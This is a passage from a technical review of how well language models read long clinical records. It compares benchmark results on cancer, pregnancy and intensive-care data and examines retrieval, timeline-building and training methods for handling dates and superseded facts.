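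| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) | 61.3 | 40.6 |
| Poro-2-70B (2025) | 92.6 | 6.2 |
| Poro-2-8B (2025) | 74.5 | 0.9 |

The stronger models lost little accuracy. Each group has about 416 questions, so chance alone could explain Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 2.6 points, but it is a less likely explanation for the drops of four and five points.

Small losses in accuracy can mean many more errors. The error rate of Llama-3.1-70B, for example, rose from 3.6% to 6.2%. The specialist also reviewed the 78 answers by this model that the grading program had marked wrong, and judged that 48 of them, or 2.9% of all the model's answers, could affect diagnosis or treatment. For 16 questions, the model answered one phrasing correctly but made a clinically significant error on another.

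R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model, lost 21 points. Some of that loss may come from the test's limit on reply length. The R1-Distill models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers cut off replies at 1,000 tokens. At least one reply from the 70B version reached this limit. If longer records lead to longer reasoning, the limit will have prevented more answers in the group with the longest records.

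The two Poro-2 models, which specialise in Finnish, collapsed because they accept at most 8,192 tokens and the longest records exceeded that.

### Different patients and different questions

The researchers don't attribute even the smaller losses to length alone, because the four groups contain different patients and a different mix of questions. They asked about tumours and treatment only if the patient had confirmed invasive cancer, so 168 patients had a question about the year of their first diagnosis, but only 75 had one about whether they received drug treatment before surgery. The models averaged 89% on the first question and 63% on the second, which requires putting events in order. Patients with invasive cancer probably have longer records, since each operation and course of treatment adds notes.

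A change in the mix of easy and hard questions could produce losses like those in the table even if length had no effect. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy questions and 85% of hard ones right, however long the record. If hard questions make up 10% of the shortest group and 35% of the longest, its score will fall from 95.8% to 92.8%, a larger drop than Llama-3.1-70B's.

The effect of length could also be larger than the table shows. The researchers dropped the 12.6% of answers that the specialist changed between the two rounds. If these doubtful cases were more common with long records, the test left out some of the questions on which length does the most harm.

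### One decision with three amounts of text

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the patient and the question the same and varying how much of the record the model could read. It used Chinese-language records of 976 pregnancies from one hospital. Each of its 1,500 multiple-choice questions concerns a decision point, a moment in care when a doctor must choose based on the evidence available by then. The model cannot read anything recorded after that point.

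The questions were based on rules that language models extracted from textbooks and guidelines, such as what to do when a test result passes a certain threshold. A program searched for patients to whom each rule applied, and other models checked the matches and wrote the questions. Three resident doctors who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed 100 of the answers. They judged 96 correct, one wrong and three uncertain by majority vote.

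The average record up to the decision had 30,800 tokens. It contained 479 laboratory tests, 82 measurements of vital signs, 25 clinical notes, six ultrasound reports and three medication entries. Each model answered every question from three inputs: a short list of selected evidence, all the records from the day of the decision, and the full context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 17 models.

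| Model | Selected evidence | Same-day records | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (2026) | 78.2 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 58.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (2026) | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

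All 17 models scored lower with full context than with selected evidence, by 8 to 23 points, and by 14.5 on average. Each score is uncertain by only two to three points, so this gap is real. None of the 17 was a leading laboratory's best model, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the open-weight ones, so stronger models may have a smaller gap.

### What the selected evidence isolates

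In the Finnish study, a very sick patient with a long record and a difficult question lowers the average accuracy for long records. In ObGynLongBench, such a patient's question counts once in each column, so its difficulty can't by itself create a gap between the columns. Comparing the columns also separates difficulty reading the record from gaps in medical knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the relevant medical rule will probably answer incorrectly even when given the evidence.

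Many of the errors have nothing to do with the length of the record. Gemini 3 Flash got 31.3% of the questions wrong with full context and 20.9% wrong with selected evidence. If it failed on mostly the same questions both times, about two thirds of its full-context errors are unrelated to length. On the same assumption, the share is 60 to 64% for the other three commercial models.

The remaining third is harder to interpret because the selected evidence differs from the full record in more than length. The items were chosen because they support the correct answer, so evidence that might support another answer is mostly missing. The model also reads in its instructions that a physician chose the items and that they cover what is relevant, although a language model collected them. The model therefore no longer has to search the record, decide what matters or weigh conflicting findings. The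 14.5-point gap includes the effect of all this help, so it is best read as an upper limit on the harm done by length alone.

Two other results suggest that length alone does much less harm. When Xiang and colleagues used retrieval to cut the input for three Qwen3.5 models from about 31,000 tokens to 4,300, accuracy barely changed (58.9%, against 59.6% with full context), though retrieval may have missed some of the evidence. 14 of the 17 models did better with full context than with only the same day's records, so for them the information in the earlier notes helped more than the extra text hurt.

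The three exceptions, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Hulu-Med and Lingshu, were all medical models. Only MedGemma's loss, 6.8 points, is clearly more than chance. Xiang and colleagues link these losses to context windows of less than 256,000 tokens, but their own results don't fit that explanation. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B, which have the same 131,000-token window as MedGemma, gained 2.5 and 4.6 points from the full history. Most of the records would have fitted comfortably in any of these windows.

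Accuracy seems to depend more on what a question asks for than on the number of tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 94.7% of questions correctly on the longest Finnish records, where most answers are stated facts, such as which breast had the tumour. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 60.1% of the pregnancy decisions right with full context, and still only 76.9% when given just the selected evidence. The two tests also differ in language and format, but length is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

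### Accuracy and use of evidence in longer pregnancy records

Xiang and colleagues also sorted the full-context questions into four groups by length. Accuracy across the 17 models fell from each group to the next longer one. This comparison has the same weakness as the Finnish one, because the longest records belong to decisions late in pregnancy, which may be harder. The published comparison by length covers only full context, so it can't rule out harder decisions as the explanation. Scores with selected evidence for the same four groups could rule this out if they stayed level while the full-context scores fell.

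To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rate from 0 to 5 how well six models' explanations used the selected evidence. The ratings also fell as records got longer. Three other models rated a sample of 100 and mostly agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the ratings don't depend much on which model does the rating.

The ratings of the explanations are weaker as evidence of a cause. The prompt required each model to give its chosen option first and then a brief explanation. A model with its reasoning turned off was therefore explaining a choice it had already made, and its explanation may not show which parts of the record affected that choice. A low rating could also mean either that the model never found the evidence or that it found the evidence and didn't mention it.

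Across all 1,500 questions, all 17 models did worse on patients' later decisions than on their first ones, by 5.4 points on average. A further analysis looked at 240 patients with two successive decision points. Six models did no worse on these patients' second decisions than on other patients' first decisions made after 30 weeks of pregnancy, and the scores were within 2.3 points of each other. The stage of pregnancy therefore seems to explain much of the 5.4-point difference. This could be because records are longer in the later weeks or because the decisions are harder.

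Errors also tended to recur in the same patient. When Haiku 4.5 got a patient's first decision right, it got the second right 61.4% of the time, compared with 48.8% when it got the first wrong. But for Gemini 3 Flash the two figures were almost equal, at 67.3% and 66.7%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model that misreads a patient's history once is more likely to fail on it again.

That is plausible, and it would matter for a tool that follows one patient for months. But the model answered the two questions separately, so the first error can't have led to the second. Some records may be confusing, or both questions may concern a condition that the model handles badly. The numbers of patients are also small. Haiku's percentages correspond to 97 of 158 and 40 of 82, and even this difference, the largest of the six, could just about be due to chance.

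### How a longer record could cause errors

Researchers have proposed several ways in which length could do harm, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Truncation is the simplest cause of error. If a record is longer than the model's context window, the software has to cut part of it or give the model more text than it can handle. For example, Poro-2-70B correctly answered 90.6% of the 955 questions with records that fitted in 8,192 tokens, but only 6.2% of the questions with records in the longest quarter.

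Missing facts alone can't explain such a low score. Many of the questions offered only "yes", "no" and "unknown" as answers, so a model that guessed would have done better. The question came after the record in the prompt, so if the end of the prompt was cut off, the question would have been lost. Alternatively, the excess text may have stopped the model from producing a usable answer.

A hospital would soon notice a tool that failed this badly, but one that silently dropped the oldest notes would be more dangerous because its answers would still look normal. Larger context windows have made truncation rarer, but the average Stanford record would still not fit in a 200,000-token window.

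Earlier research paid the most attention to **position in the text**. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 20 or 30 short passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the passage was in the middle, and at worst was no better than with no passages at all. In a patient record sorted by date, the middle would contain the notes from the middle years of an illness.

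This finding is now mainly of historical interest for the strongest models. OpenAI's MRCR is a harder test of the same ability. The model is given a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, eight in the usual version, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports that at a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%. All three models date from early 2026.

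Later that year the scores rose steeply. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, the results are:

| Length of the conversation (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to a million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

These scores separate length from difficulty better than either clinical study. The number of similar requests stays at eight as the surrounding text grows, and the longer conversations don't involve sicker patients. Sol's score still fell by about 18 points, which is good evidence that length alone can cause errors. Astra's fell by less than four. Astra made no errors on the conversations in the first row, which are about as long as the average Stanford record.

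Cheaper models still perform worse on long inputs. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna, a budget model, scored 41.3% on MRCR while Sol scored 91.5%, although Luna nearly matches Sol on most other tests. A hospital that chooses a budget model because long records are expensive to process could still have trouble locating facts in them.

**Similar but irrelevant passages** might mislead a model even when it can read the whole text. Few of the 479 laboratory tests in the average pregnancy record matter for any one decision, and many report the same measurement on different days. MedGemma did worse when given the full history instead of one day's records, and models invented potassium values in ClinTraceBench. Both results fit this explanation, but neither experiment added irrelevant passages while keeping everything else the same.

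MRCR comes closer, because its eight requests are nearly alike and Astra can evidently tell them apart. But the MRCR question names the passage the model should find, which a clinical question often doesn't do. To recognise cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver disorder that causes itching, a doctor has to combine the symptoms, bile acids, liver enzymes and week of pregnancy. The models in the study by Xiang and colleagues did badly on this condition and well on routine prenatal care, where standard tests take place at known weeks. They may have struggled to pick out the right results, or cholestasis may just be a harder medical problem.

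**Superseded facts** also accumulate as a record grows. The Finnish questions, apart from the one about the first diagnosis, covered events since 2015, but the models could also read the older notes. For a patient who had cancer in both 2009 and 2018, a model that gave the size of the first tumour would be wrong, even if it copied the figure correctly. Similarly, in pregnancy records, a positive result from the wrong week may not count for a screening decision, and high blood pressure means something different before 20 weeks than after.

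Reviewers have found outdated copied text in real notes, which makes this explanation plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Neither study counted how often a wrong answer was an old value. A researcher could test the explanation by adding an outdated result to some records and the same amount of neutral text to others. If accuracy fell only in the records with the outdated result, the added length would not be the cause.

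### Combining facts from very long texts

Astra's MRCR scores measure its ability to locate information, which tests with known answers had already shown to be easier than aggregation. OpenAI's announcement gives no long-context score for aggregation, so the best evidence on it comes from general tests of slightly older models.

The records in the two clinical studies are not long by current standards. *You don't need long context* (2026) counts a text as long only if it approaches or exceeds 256,000 tokens, over eight times the length of the average pregnancy record. Errors on records of 30,000 tokens are therefore more likely to come from the task than from the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this view. On artificial texts of 128,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on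 several basic tasks. When the researchers made the tasks harder without lengthening the texts, every model's score fell sharply.

Aggregation is one of the operations that remain difficult for language models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard set of long-context tests, as largely solved by the leading models, but does not describe OOLONG-synth that way. OOLONG-synth joins many short items into a long document and has questions about the whole collection. To answer them, a model has to classify the items and combine the results, much as it would to count the visits at which a patient's creatinine was above 1.2.

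Longer text also makes some of these tasks harder. In GraphWalks, the text is a long list of links between invented points. One task is to find every point that links directly to a given one. According to Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos 5 (2026) scored 97.5 out of 100 on this task with a million tokens. In the other task, the model follows the links outward, so each step depends on the one before. Mythos 5's score on this task fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Opus 4.8's (2026) fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

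Mythos 5 could therefore collect scattered facts of one kind from a very long text, but it lost accuracy when it needed one fact to know which to look for next. A phase comparison requires this second kind of search, because the dates of a treatment determine which results to look for. The GraphWalks scores suggest that even a strong model from mid-2026 would do this less well in a record of a million tokens than in one of 256,000, though part of the drop in scores may occur because longer lists have longer answers.

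Long outputs are a separate problem. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave seven open-weight models documents of about 65,000 tokens that required answers of about 61,000 tokens, and counted a document as complete only if every item in the answer was correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, completing 41 of 240 documents (17.1%), and four models completed none. The instructions told the models not to reason before answering, so these are not the best scores they could reach.

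The standard is also very strict. If an answer has 1,000 items and a model gets each one right 99.8% of the time, only about 13.5% of its answers will be entirely correct, despite averaging just two errors each. Two errors might be harmless in a ten-year timeline of every test result and dose change, unless one of them is in the date a drug was stopped.

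## Experiments that reorganise the record or retrain the model

If a model gets a question wrong because it didn't find the right note, giving it that note should fix the answer. If it loses track of when things happened, adding dates should help. Since 2025 researchers have tried several such repairs, and each one also tests what the model was missing. Most of the repairs change several things at once, so few of the tests isolate a single cause. Most of the models tested were also small or are now old.

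### Selecting passages from the history

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) is a benchmark built from the histories of 100 hospital patients. A language model turned the discharge summary and other data from each admission into a conversation between doctor and patient, and the conversations appear in date order. The average history covers about 30 admissions and 74,512 tokens. Some questions concern a single admission, such as why the doctors withheld a blood thinner (because the site of a tube might have bled). Others ask the model to compare admissions, count how often something happened, or describe how a condition progressed. The rest have no answer in the history, so the model should abstain.

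Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, put 1,000 of these questions to four small open-weight models: Qwen3-8B (2025), GLM-4-9B (2024), Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023). Each model answered every question from five versions of the history:

- full context, cut off where the history exceeded the model's context window
- recent context, meaning only the latest admissions
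- episodic retrieval, meaning the passages of conversation most similar to the question
- semantic retrieval, meaning the most similar facts from a list that another small model had extracted, with at most ten facts per admission
- hybrid retrieval, a mix of those passages and facts

Every version except full context had a limit of 7,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over Qwen3, GLM-4 and Llama 3.2. It leaves out Mistral, which with full context gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions.

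| What the question asks for | Full | Recent | Episodic | Semantic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a care plan, one admission | 72 | 52 | 80 | 62 | 82 |
| Medical reasoning, one admission | 67 | 40 | 73 | 56 | 74 |
| Comparison of admissions | 55 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 55 |
| Frequency of an event | 43 | 35 | 44 | 35 | 47 |
| Progression over time | 50 | 33 | 48 | 43 | 51 |
| Abstention, one admission | 21 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
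| Abstention, several admissions | 7 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 21 |

Selecting passages helped models locate information. Hybrid retrieval scored 7 and 10 points higher than full context on the two kinds of question about a single admission. It made almost no difference on questions about comparisons or progression over time, the closest equivalents here to phase comparison and summarising change. Its four-point gain on frequency questions, a form of aggregating, may be due to chance, since each score is based on about 143 questions.

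The models may have failed to combine the evidence, or the search may have missed some of the admissions they needed. Akinrele and colleagues didn't include a run that supplied exactly the supporting admissions, which the benchmark lists for each answerable question. Such a run would distinguish between the two explanations.

The headline result exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. Across all four models, accuracy on answerable questions averaged 45% with full context and 63% with hybrid retrieval, but excluding Mistral's failed run changes these averages to 57% and 62%. Qwen3's context window of 32,000 tokens was also too small for the average history. GLM-4 and Llama 3.2 have windows of 128,000 tokens, and each gained only about two percentage points from hybrid retrieval. This suggests that selecting passages greatly reduced the input to these models but made them only slightly more accurate.

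Each shortcut caused different errors. With recent context, GLM-4's accuracy fell from 84% when the evidence was near the end of the history to 40% when it was more than 20 admissions back, while hybrid retrieval still scored 60% at that distance. Semantic retrieval did much worse than episodic retrieval on the reasons for care plans, probably because the extracted facts included what the doctors did but not why, as happened with the memory systems in ClinTraceBench. Models using retrieval were also poor at abstaining, and even with episodic retrieval only about half of the admissions they cited were correct.

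Weak abstention seems to be a problem with small models. In *MedLoCoMo*'s tests, GPT-5.1 (2025) abstained on 90% of the unanswerable questions when given the full context. It correctly answered 88% of the questions about one admission, but only 40% of those about several. Caution may explain some of that gap. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B abstained correctly less often than Qwen3.5-27B (39% against 92%), but it got more of the questions about several admissions right (45% against 31%).

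*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* reports a more general advantage for retrieval over full context, across multiple-choice, extractive and open-ended questions. But its dataset pairs each question with a single most relevant note, so the questions mainly test whether a model can locate information, a task where the other comparison also found that retrieval helped.

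### How similarity search misses the note that stopped a drug

Similarity search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, without checking whether those passages are still true.

Suppose that at visit 6 a doctor asks whether the patient with the kidney injury is taking ibuprofen, and the software has room for two passages. These are the relevant ones:

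- Visit 2: "Started ibuprofen for back pain."
- Visit 3: "Kidney injury, probably from the NSAID. Stopped today."
- Visit 5: "Current medications: ibuprofen."

NSAIDs are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The passages from visits 2 and 5 name the drug, and the copied medication list at visit 5 nearly restates the question, so these two will probably rank highest. The model then reads that the patient started ibuprofen at visit 2 and was on it at visit 5, and makes a temporal error by answering yes. In a real record, the list might be copied into ten notes and fill even a much larger selection.

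Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, argue that this is a general weakness. Cancer records repeat the diagnosis in note after note, while a recurrence or a change of treatment may appear only once. They propose spreading a limited number of retrieved passages over the patient's history. Their example of the problem is also invented, and their measurements support the proposal much less clearly than their argument does.

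In the main study, GPT-5 (2025) tried to date 11 milestones, such as the confirmation of the cancer and the start of each treatment, for 20 patients. The software ran 13 searches per patient, each on a topic such as surgery or scans. Ordinary search took the 50 entries (single facts or rows of data) most similar to each topic. The time-spread version took up to 15 from every three-month window. GPT-5 dated 54% of the milestones with the time-spread version and 39% with ordinary search. The time-spread version did better for 14 patients and worse for one.

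However, the time-spread version also supplied about ten times as much evidence, 496 entries per search, which could account for the entire improvement. More material did not always help, since a third version with 965 entries per search dated only 55%.

A smaller study of five patients fixed the number of entries at 50, 100 or 200 and used one general search. Spreading the entries evenly over time covered at least 95% of the three-month periods that had any entries, while ordinary search covered 48 to 64%. Yet all five methods dated between 22% and 29% of the milestones, and none was consistently best. Five patients are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the study found no sign that spreading the entries helps by itself.

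The ibuprofen example suggests one possible reason. If the software takes one passage from each visit, it will include the note that stopped the drug, but it will return six passages instead of two. If it can return only two, one from visits 1 to 3 and one from visits 4 to 6, it will probably pick the note that started ibuprofen and the copied list again, because it still ranks passages by similarity within each period. It can therefore cover the whole history and still miss the most important change in each period.

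Sahoo and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they kept the evidence the same and added ten rules to the model's instructions, specifying the order in which milestones should occur. The share of milestone pairs in the wrong order fell from 8% to 1%. Since only the instructions changed, the improvement came from the guidance about order.

However, a timeline can follow the rules and still be wrong. A cancer can progress before a treatment ends, and a rule based on the opposite order could lead the model to move or drop a correct date. The output looked more complete and orderly, but the researchers had no expert timelines to compare it with, so none of their figures measures accuracy. The milestones are a rough test of how well the model summarises change.

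### Why more notes did not reliably improve summaries

*Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used much shorter inputs. In one task, models wrote the assessment and plan of a daily intensive-care note, where the doctor lists the patient's problems and what to do about them. Each model received the day's data alone, the data with the previous day's note, or the data with all the earlier notes (6,875 tokens on average). The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the wording matches the real note.

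| Model | Day's data only | With previous note | With all earlier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 16.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 17.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 15.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 |

The previous note helped every model, but older notes added little or nothing. This was partly because Mistral could take in only about 4,000 tokens and Llama 8,000, so the extra notes often didn't fit. But Qwen had room for 128,000 tokens and still gained less than a point.

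The measure probably explains some of the pattern. Because notes contain so much copied-forward text, a model that repeats yesterday's note will match today's wording well, and older notes can't add much to its score. They would matter most for recognising what has changed, which the score barely measures.

Kruse and colleagues tested whether order matters by having models write discharge summaries from test results and other measurements in either the correct or a scrambled order. The summaries written from scrambled data scored slightly higher. They suggest that the order carried little information because patients are usually stable just before discharge. The result therefore can't show whether a model would use the order of events when it mattered.

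Retrieval gave mixed results. For the daily notes with one previous note, it raised Qwen's score from 20.7 to 25.4 but lowered Llama's from 33.2 to 22.1. Step-by-step prompting, in which the model first listed the important events with their times and then wrote the note, did not improve results overall. The model still had the original data alongside its list, so the list did not remove any information. But it did take up scarce room in models with small context windows.

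The models did worst at predicting whether a patient would receive one of six diagnoses within a year. For coeliac disease, Qwen was right 96.1% of the time but identified no true cases; always answering "no" would have scored 96.5%. Retrieval helped it find some cases of coeliac disease and heart attack, but none of lupus or pancreatic cancer.

An emergency physician also reviewed ten pairs of Qwen's discharge summaries, each pair written with and without retrieval. The summaries written with retrieval had fewer hallucinations and were more relevant, but both versions kept diagnoses that were outdated or that doctors had ruled out. The review was very small, but the inputs averaged no more than about 2,000 tokens, so superseded facts can cause errors in summarising changes over time even when the text is short.

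### Training a model on dated questions

Instead of changing the record, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, changed the model. They used instruction tuning, which adjusts a model by showing it many questions with good answers. The procedure had five steps:

1. They divided patients' records into stretches of several visits, short enough for the model to read.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) read each stretch and wrote questions and answers about it, along with the dates of the visits that supported each answer.
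3. They calculated where each date fell within its stretch, using P = (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min). T is the date of the evidence, and T_min and T_max are the dates of the first and last visits. P runs from 0 to 1, so if the six visits of the ibuprofen patient were evenly spaced, visit 3 would be at 0.4.
4. They built three training sets from the same patients. One concentrated on the last quarter of the stretch, one on its two ends, and one covered it evenly.
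5. They trained the model on 5,000 question-answer pairs, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model as it was.

The position formula showed that the training data was biased toward the beginning and end of each stretch, because Gemini, without guidance, wrote most of its questions about those parts. A model trained on these questions might also give too little weight to the middle.

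The researchers tested the result on MedAlign, a set of instructions written by clinicians, and on their own TIMER-Bench, whose questions each need evidence from several dates. GPT-4o-mini (2024) judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it found correct and complete.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | After training | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlign, correct | 46.5 | 53.5 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
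| MedAlign, complete | 29.7 | 37.3 | 41.9 | 43.2 |
| TIMER-Bench, correct | 58.0 | 64.7 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| TIMER-Bench, complete | 34.6 | 46.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 |

Training improved Llama by 7 to 12 points but hardly changed Qwen. Even without training, Qwen beat the trained Llama on every measure, so in 2025 switching from Llama to Qwen would have brought a larger gain than training Llama.

When Cui and colleagues instead trained Llama on short, general medical questions, its MedAlign score stayed at about 46%. The improvement therefore came from something in the record-based questions, but not necessarily their focus on time, because those questions also gave the model practice with long records and the expected style of answer.

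The three training sets offer a better test because they differ only in where the evidence falls. On a version of TIMER-Bench with evenly spread questions, the model trained on evenly spread evidence got 64.5% right, compared with 63.7% for recent-focused and 61.7% for end-focused training. Each score is uncertain by at least five points, so these differences could easily be chance. The main results in the table also match those of the end-focused version, so covering the timeline evenly can't explain them.

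The published examples are more encouraging. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, the original Llama described a rise between June and December 2021, although the record ran to January 2023. The trained model compared December 2021 with January 2023 and reported a fall from 68 to 64 kg. The original also gave a girl's height at age 8 as her height at 9, and described another patient's hearing as improved when the record showed no improvement. The trained model answered both of these questions correctly.

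These are the right kinds of correction for comparing phases and summarising change, but they are selected examples, and there are no separate scores for each operation. On MedAlign, 71% of the questions require looking something up, so the gain there is mostly in locating information. Training evenly across the record may also have a drawback. The evenly trained model answered 50.8% of the MedAlign questions correctly, against 55.5% for the recent-focused one, probably because more than half of those questions concern the last quarter of the record.

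### Building a timeline before the summary

In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) made the dates explicit before asking for a summary. They worked with discharge summaries of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis and used Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) for three separate tasks.

1. **Extraction.** The model lists every clinical fact in the document as a short statement, including repeats.
2. **Dating.** It labels each statement in one of four ways. A date written in the statement itself counts as exact. A date that the model works out from the admission, the discharge or the surrounding text counts as approximate. Older facts without a date get the label "before admission", and anything else is indeterminate.
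3. **Summary.** The model groups statements with the same label and writes them up in date order.

Human reviewers, guided by clinicians, checked all 15,891 statements the model extracted from 52 documents of about 1,800 words each. They found 629 errors, about 4%, and 608 of these were errors in dating. Seven statements were hallucinations, and the model missed one fact.

Finding facts and dating them seem to be separate abilities. MedGemma 27B (2025) scored 4.98 out of 5 for completeness but 2.67 for its dates. Mistral Small, one of the smaller models trained on timelines that Gemini had produced, improved from 0.28 to 0.85 out of 1 at extraction but only from 0.57 to 0.73 at dating. Another, Gemma 4 31B (2026), became slightly worse at dating.

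The timeline also introduced an error that wasn't in the original text. In 151 cases, the model assigned a date tied to the hospital stay to a drug the patient was already taking. Anyone who used that timeline for a phase comparison would think the drug began at admission, and might credit or blame it for what happened next.

The summaries left out about half of the medical concepts in the source. Much of this was deliberate, because the instructions exclude laboratory values, vital signs, examination findings and most past history. A summary for the ibuprofen patient could report that her doctor stopped the drug, but would omit all her creatinine results. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions can also remove changes in mood, which is a serious loss in a psychiatric summary.

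Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a model that writes the summary in one pass, and they processed one discharge summary at a time. Their study therefore can't show that a timeline helps a model summarise change across visits. It also didn't test aggregation or phase comparison. The method's clearest benefit is that a reader can check each dated statement before it goes into the prose summary.

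### An automated judge and its false alarms

The same study tested how reliable an automated judge was. The researchers calibrated Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) against clinicians' judgements, then used it to check the 52 summaries for unsupported or distorted claims and wrong dates. It flagged 262 possible errors. Human reviewers upheld 39, so about 85% were false alarms.

One summary accounted for 100 of the reported errors, and people confirmed five of those. Without that summary, 79% of the reported errors were still false alarms. Nearly all the reported errors (257) concerned dates, and to check dates the judge also had to decide whether the summary had grouped events correctly.

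The judge was better at identifying which summaries had errors. It reported errors in 18 summaries, and 13 of these had at least one real error. Its ranking of the summaries by number of errors was also fairly close to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.77).

The audit of the summaries counted only how many of the errors the judge reported were real, not how many it had missed. In the earlier check of the timeline, the judge missed 169 of the 175 cases people found in which the model had given a date to a long-standing drug or personal detail that should have been marked "before admission". The judge reported 602 errors of time in total and people found 608, but many of the individual errors were different.

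This matters for the other experiments because most of them used a model to mark the answers. In the comparison of five context versions, two judge models agreed on only 79% of the answers, and no clinician checked them. Large differences between methods are probably real despite this much noise, but differences of two or three points may not be. There is little reason to trust the absolute error rates.

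### Turning the record into a graph

The most elaborate reorganisation is *CliCARE*, a 2026 system for cancer records by Li, Liang and colleagues. It turns a patient's history into a temporal knowledge graph, a network of dated, linked medical facts.

The software keeps the latest note whole and uses a small language model to pick the most informative sentences from all the earlier notes. Another model extracts events from this shorter text, such as a diagnosis or a change of treatment, and links each one to a standard medical term. The software dates each visit and puts its events in order. That order can matter, as it did at the ibuprofen patient's visit 2, where the blood test came before the drug.

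The system then compares the patient's course with the sequences of steps in treatment guidelines. It ranks the sequences by similarity, uses a language model to recheck the ranking, and links the remaining events to the chosen guideline. A final model uses the result to write a summary and recommend treatment.

Three judge models scored the output from 1 to 5. On records from a Chinese cancer hospital, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries scored 2.74 with standard retrieval and 4.98 with CliCARE. A simpler method that reads the material in parts and combines the results scored 4.53, so CliCARE's graph and guidelines added less than half a point. On American records, another retrieval method, MedRAG, scored slightly higher than CliCARE on summaries (4.48 to 4.40). Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three judges. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.7 with those of three oncologists.

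The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. They appear to have removed the parts one after another, since the version with everything removed scores exactly the same as standard retrieval. For Gemini on the Chinese records, the compressed history alone raised the summary score from 2.74 to 4.54, and matching it to guidelines added the remaining 0.43. So most of the benefit came from condensing and organising the history.

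Using the compressed history alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the shorter American records from 2.48 to 2.00, and only the full system recovered the loss, scoring 2.58. Compression probably removed useful details from records that the model could have read in full. Even the longest third of the Chinese records averaged only 9,411 tokens, so these tests provide little evidence about records of several hundred thousand tokens.

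The scores combine accuracy, completeness, clinical soundness and usefulness, so we can't tell from them which of the four operations improved. The summaries suggest some progress in summarising change, but no separate test covers locating, aggregating or comparing phases. Compression also risks omitting information at the start, because a sentence it drops can't enter the graph. If it dropped the note from visit 3, for example, the graph would show the ibuprofen patient still on the drug at visit 5.

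## Tests of clinical decisions at successive phases of an illness

Doctors often open a long record to make a decision, such as which tests to order or whether to stop a drug. A model that advises them has to work out the patient's current condition and then apply medical judgement, and an error in either step can lead to bad advice. ObGynLongBench tested successive decisions with multiple-choice questions, so a wrong answer shows that the model chose the wrong option but not which step failed. Other researchers have asked for free-text advice, in which a model can also go wrong by leaving something out.

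### Six phases of care for one cancer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, built a benchmark called NPC-RubricBench from the records of 405 patients at two hospitals in southern China. It concerns nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose and which doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. The researchers divided each patient's care into six phases and took at most one decision point from each, 941 in all:

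- **Work-up** (191): which tests does the patient still need?
- **Diagnosis** (179): what does the patient have?
- **Staging** (130): how far has the cancer spread?
- **Treatment** (177): what should the plan be?
- **Toxicity** (103): what side effects does the patient have, and what should the doctors do about them?
- **Follow-up** (161): which check-ups should come after treatment, and when?

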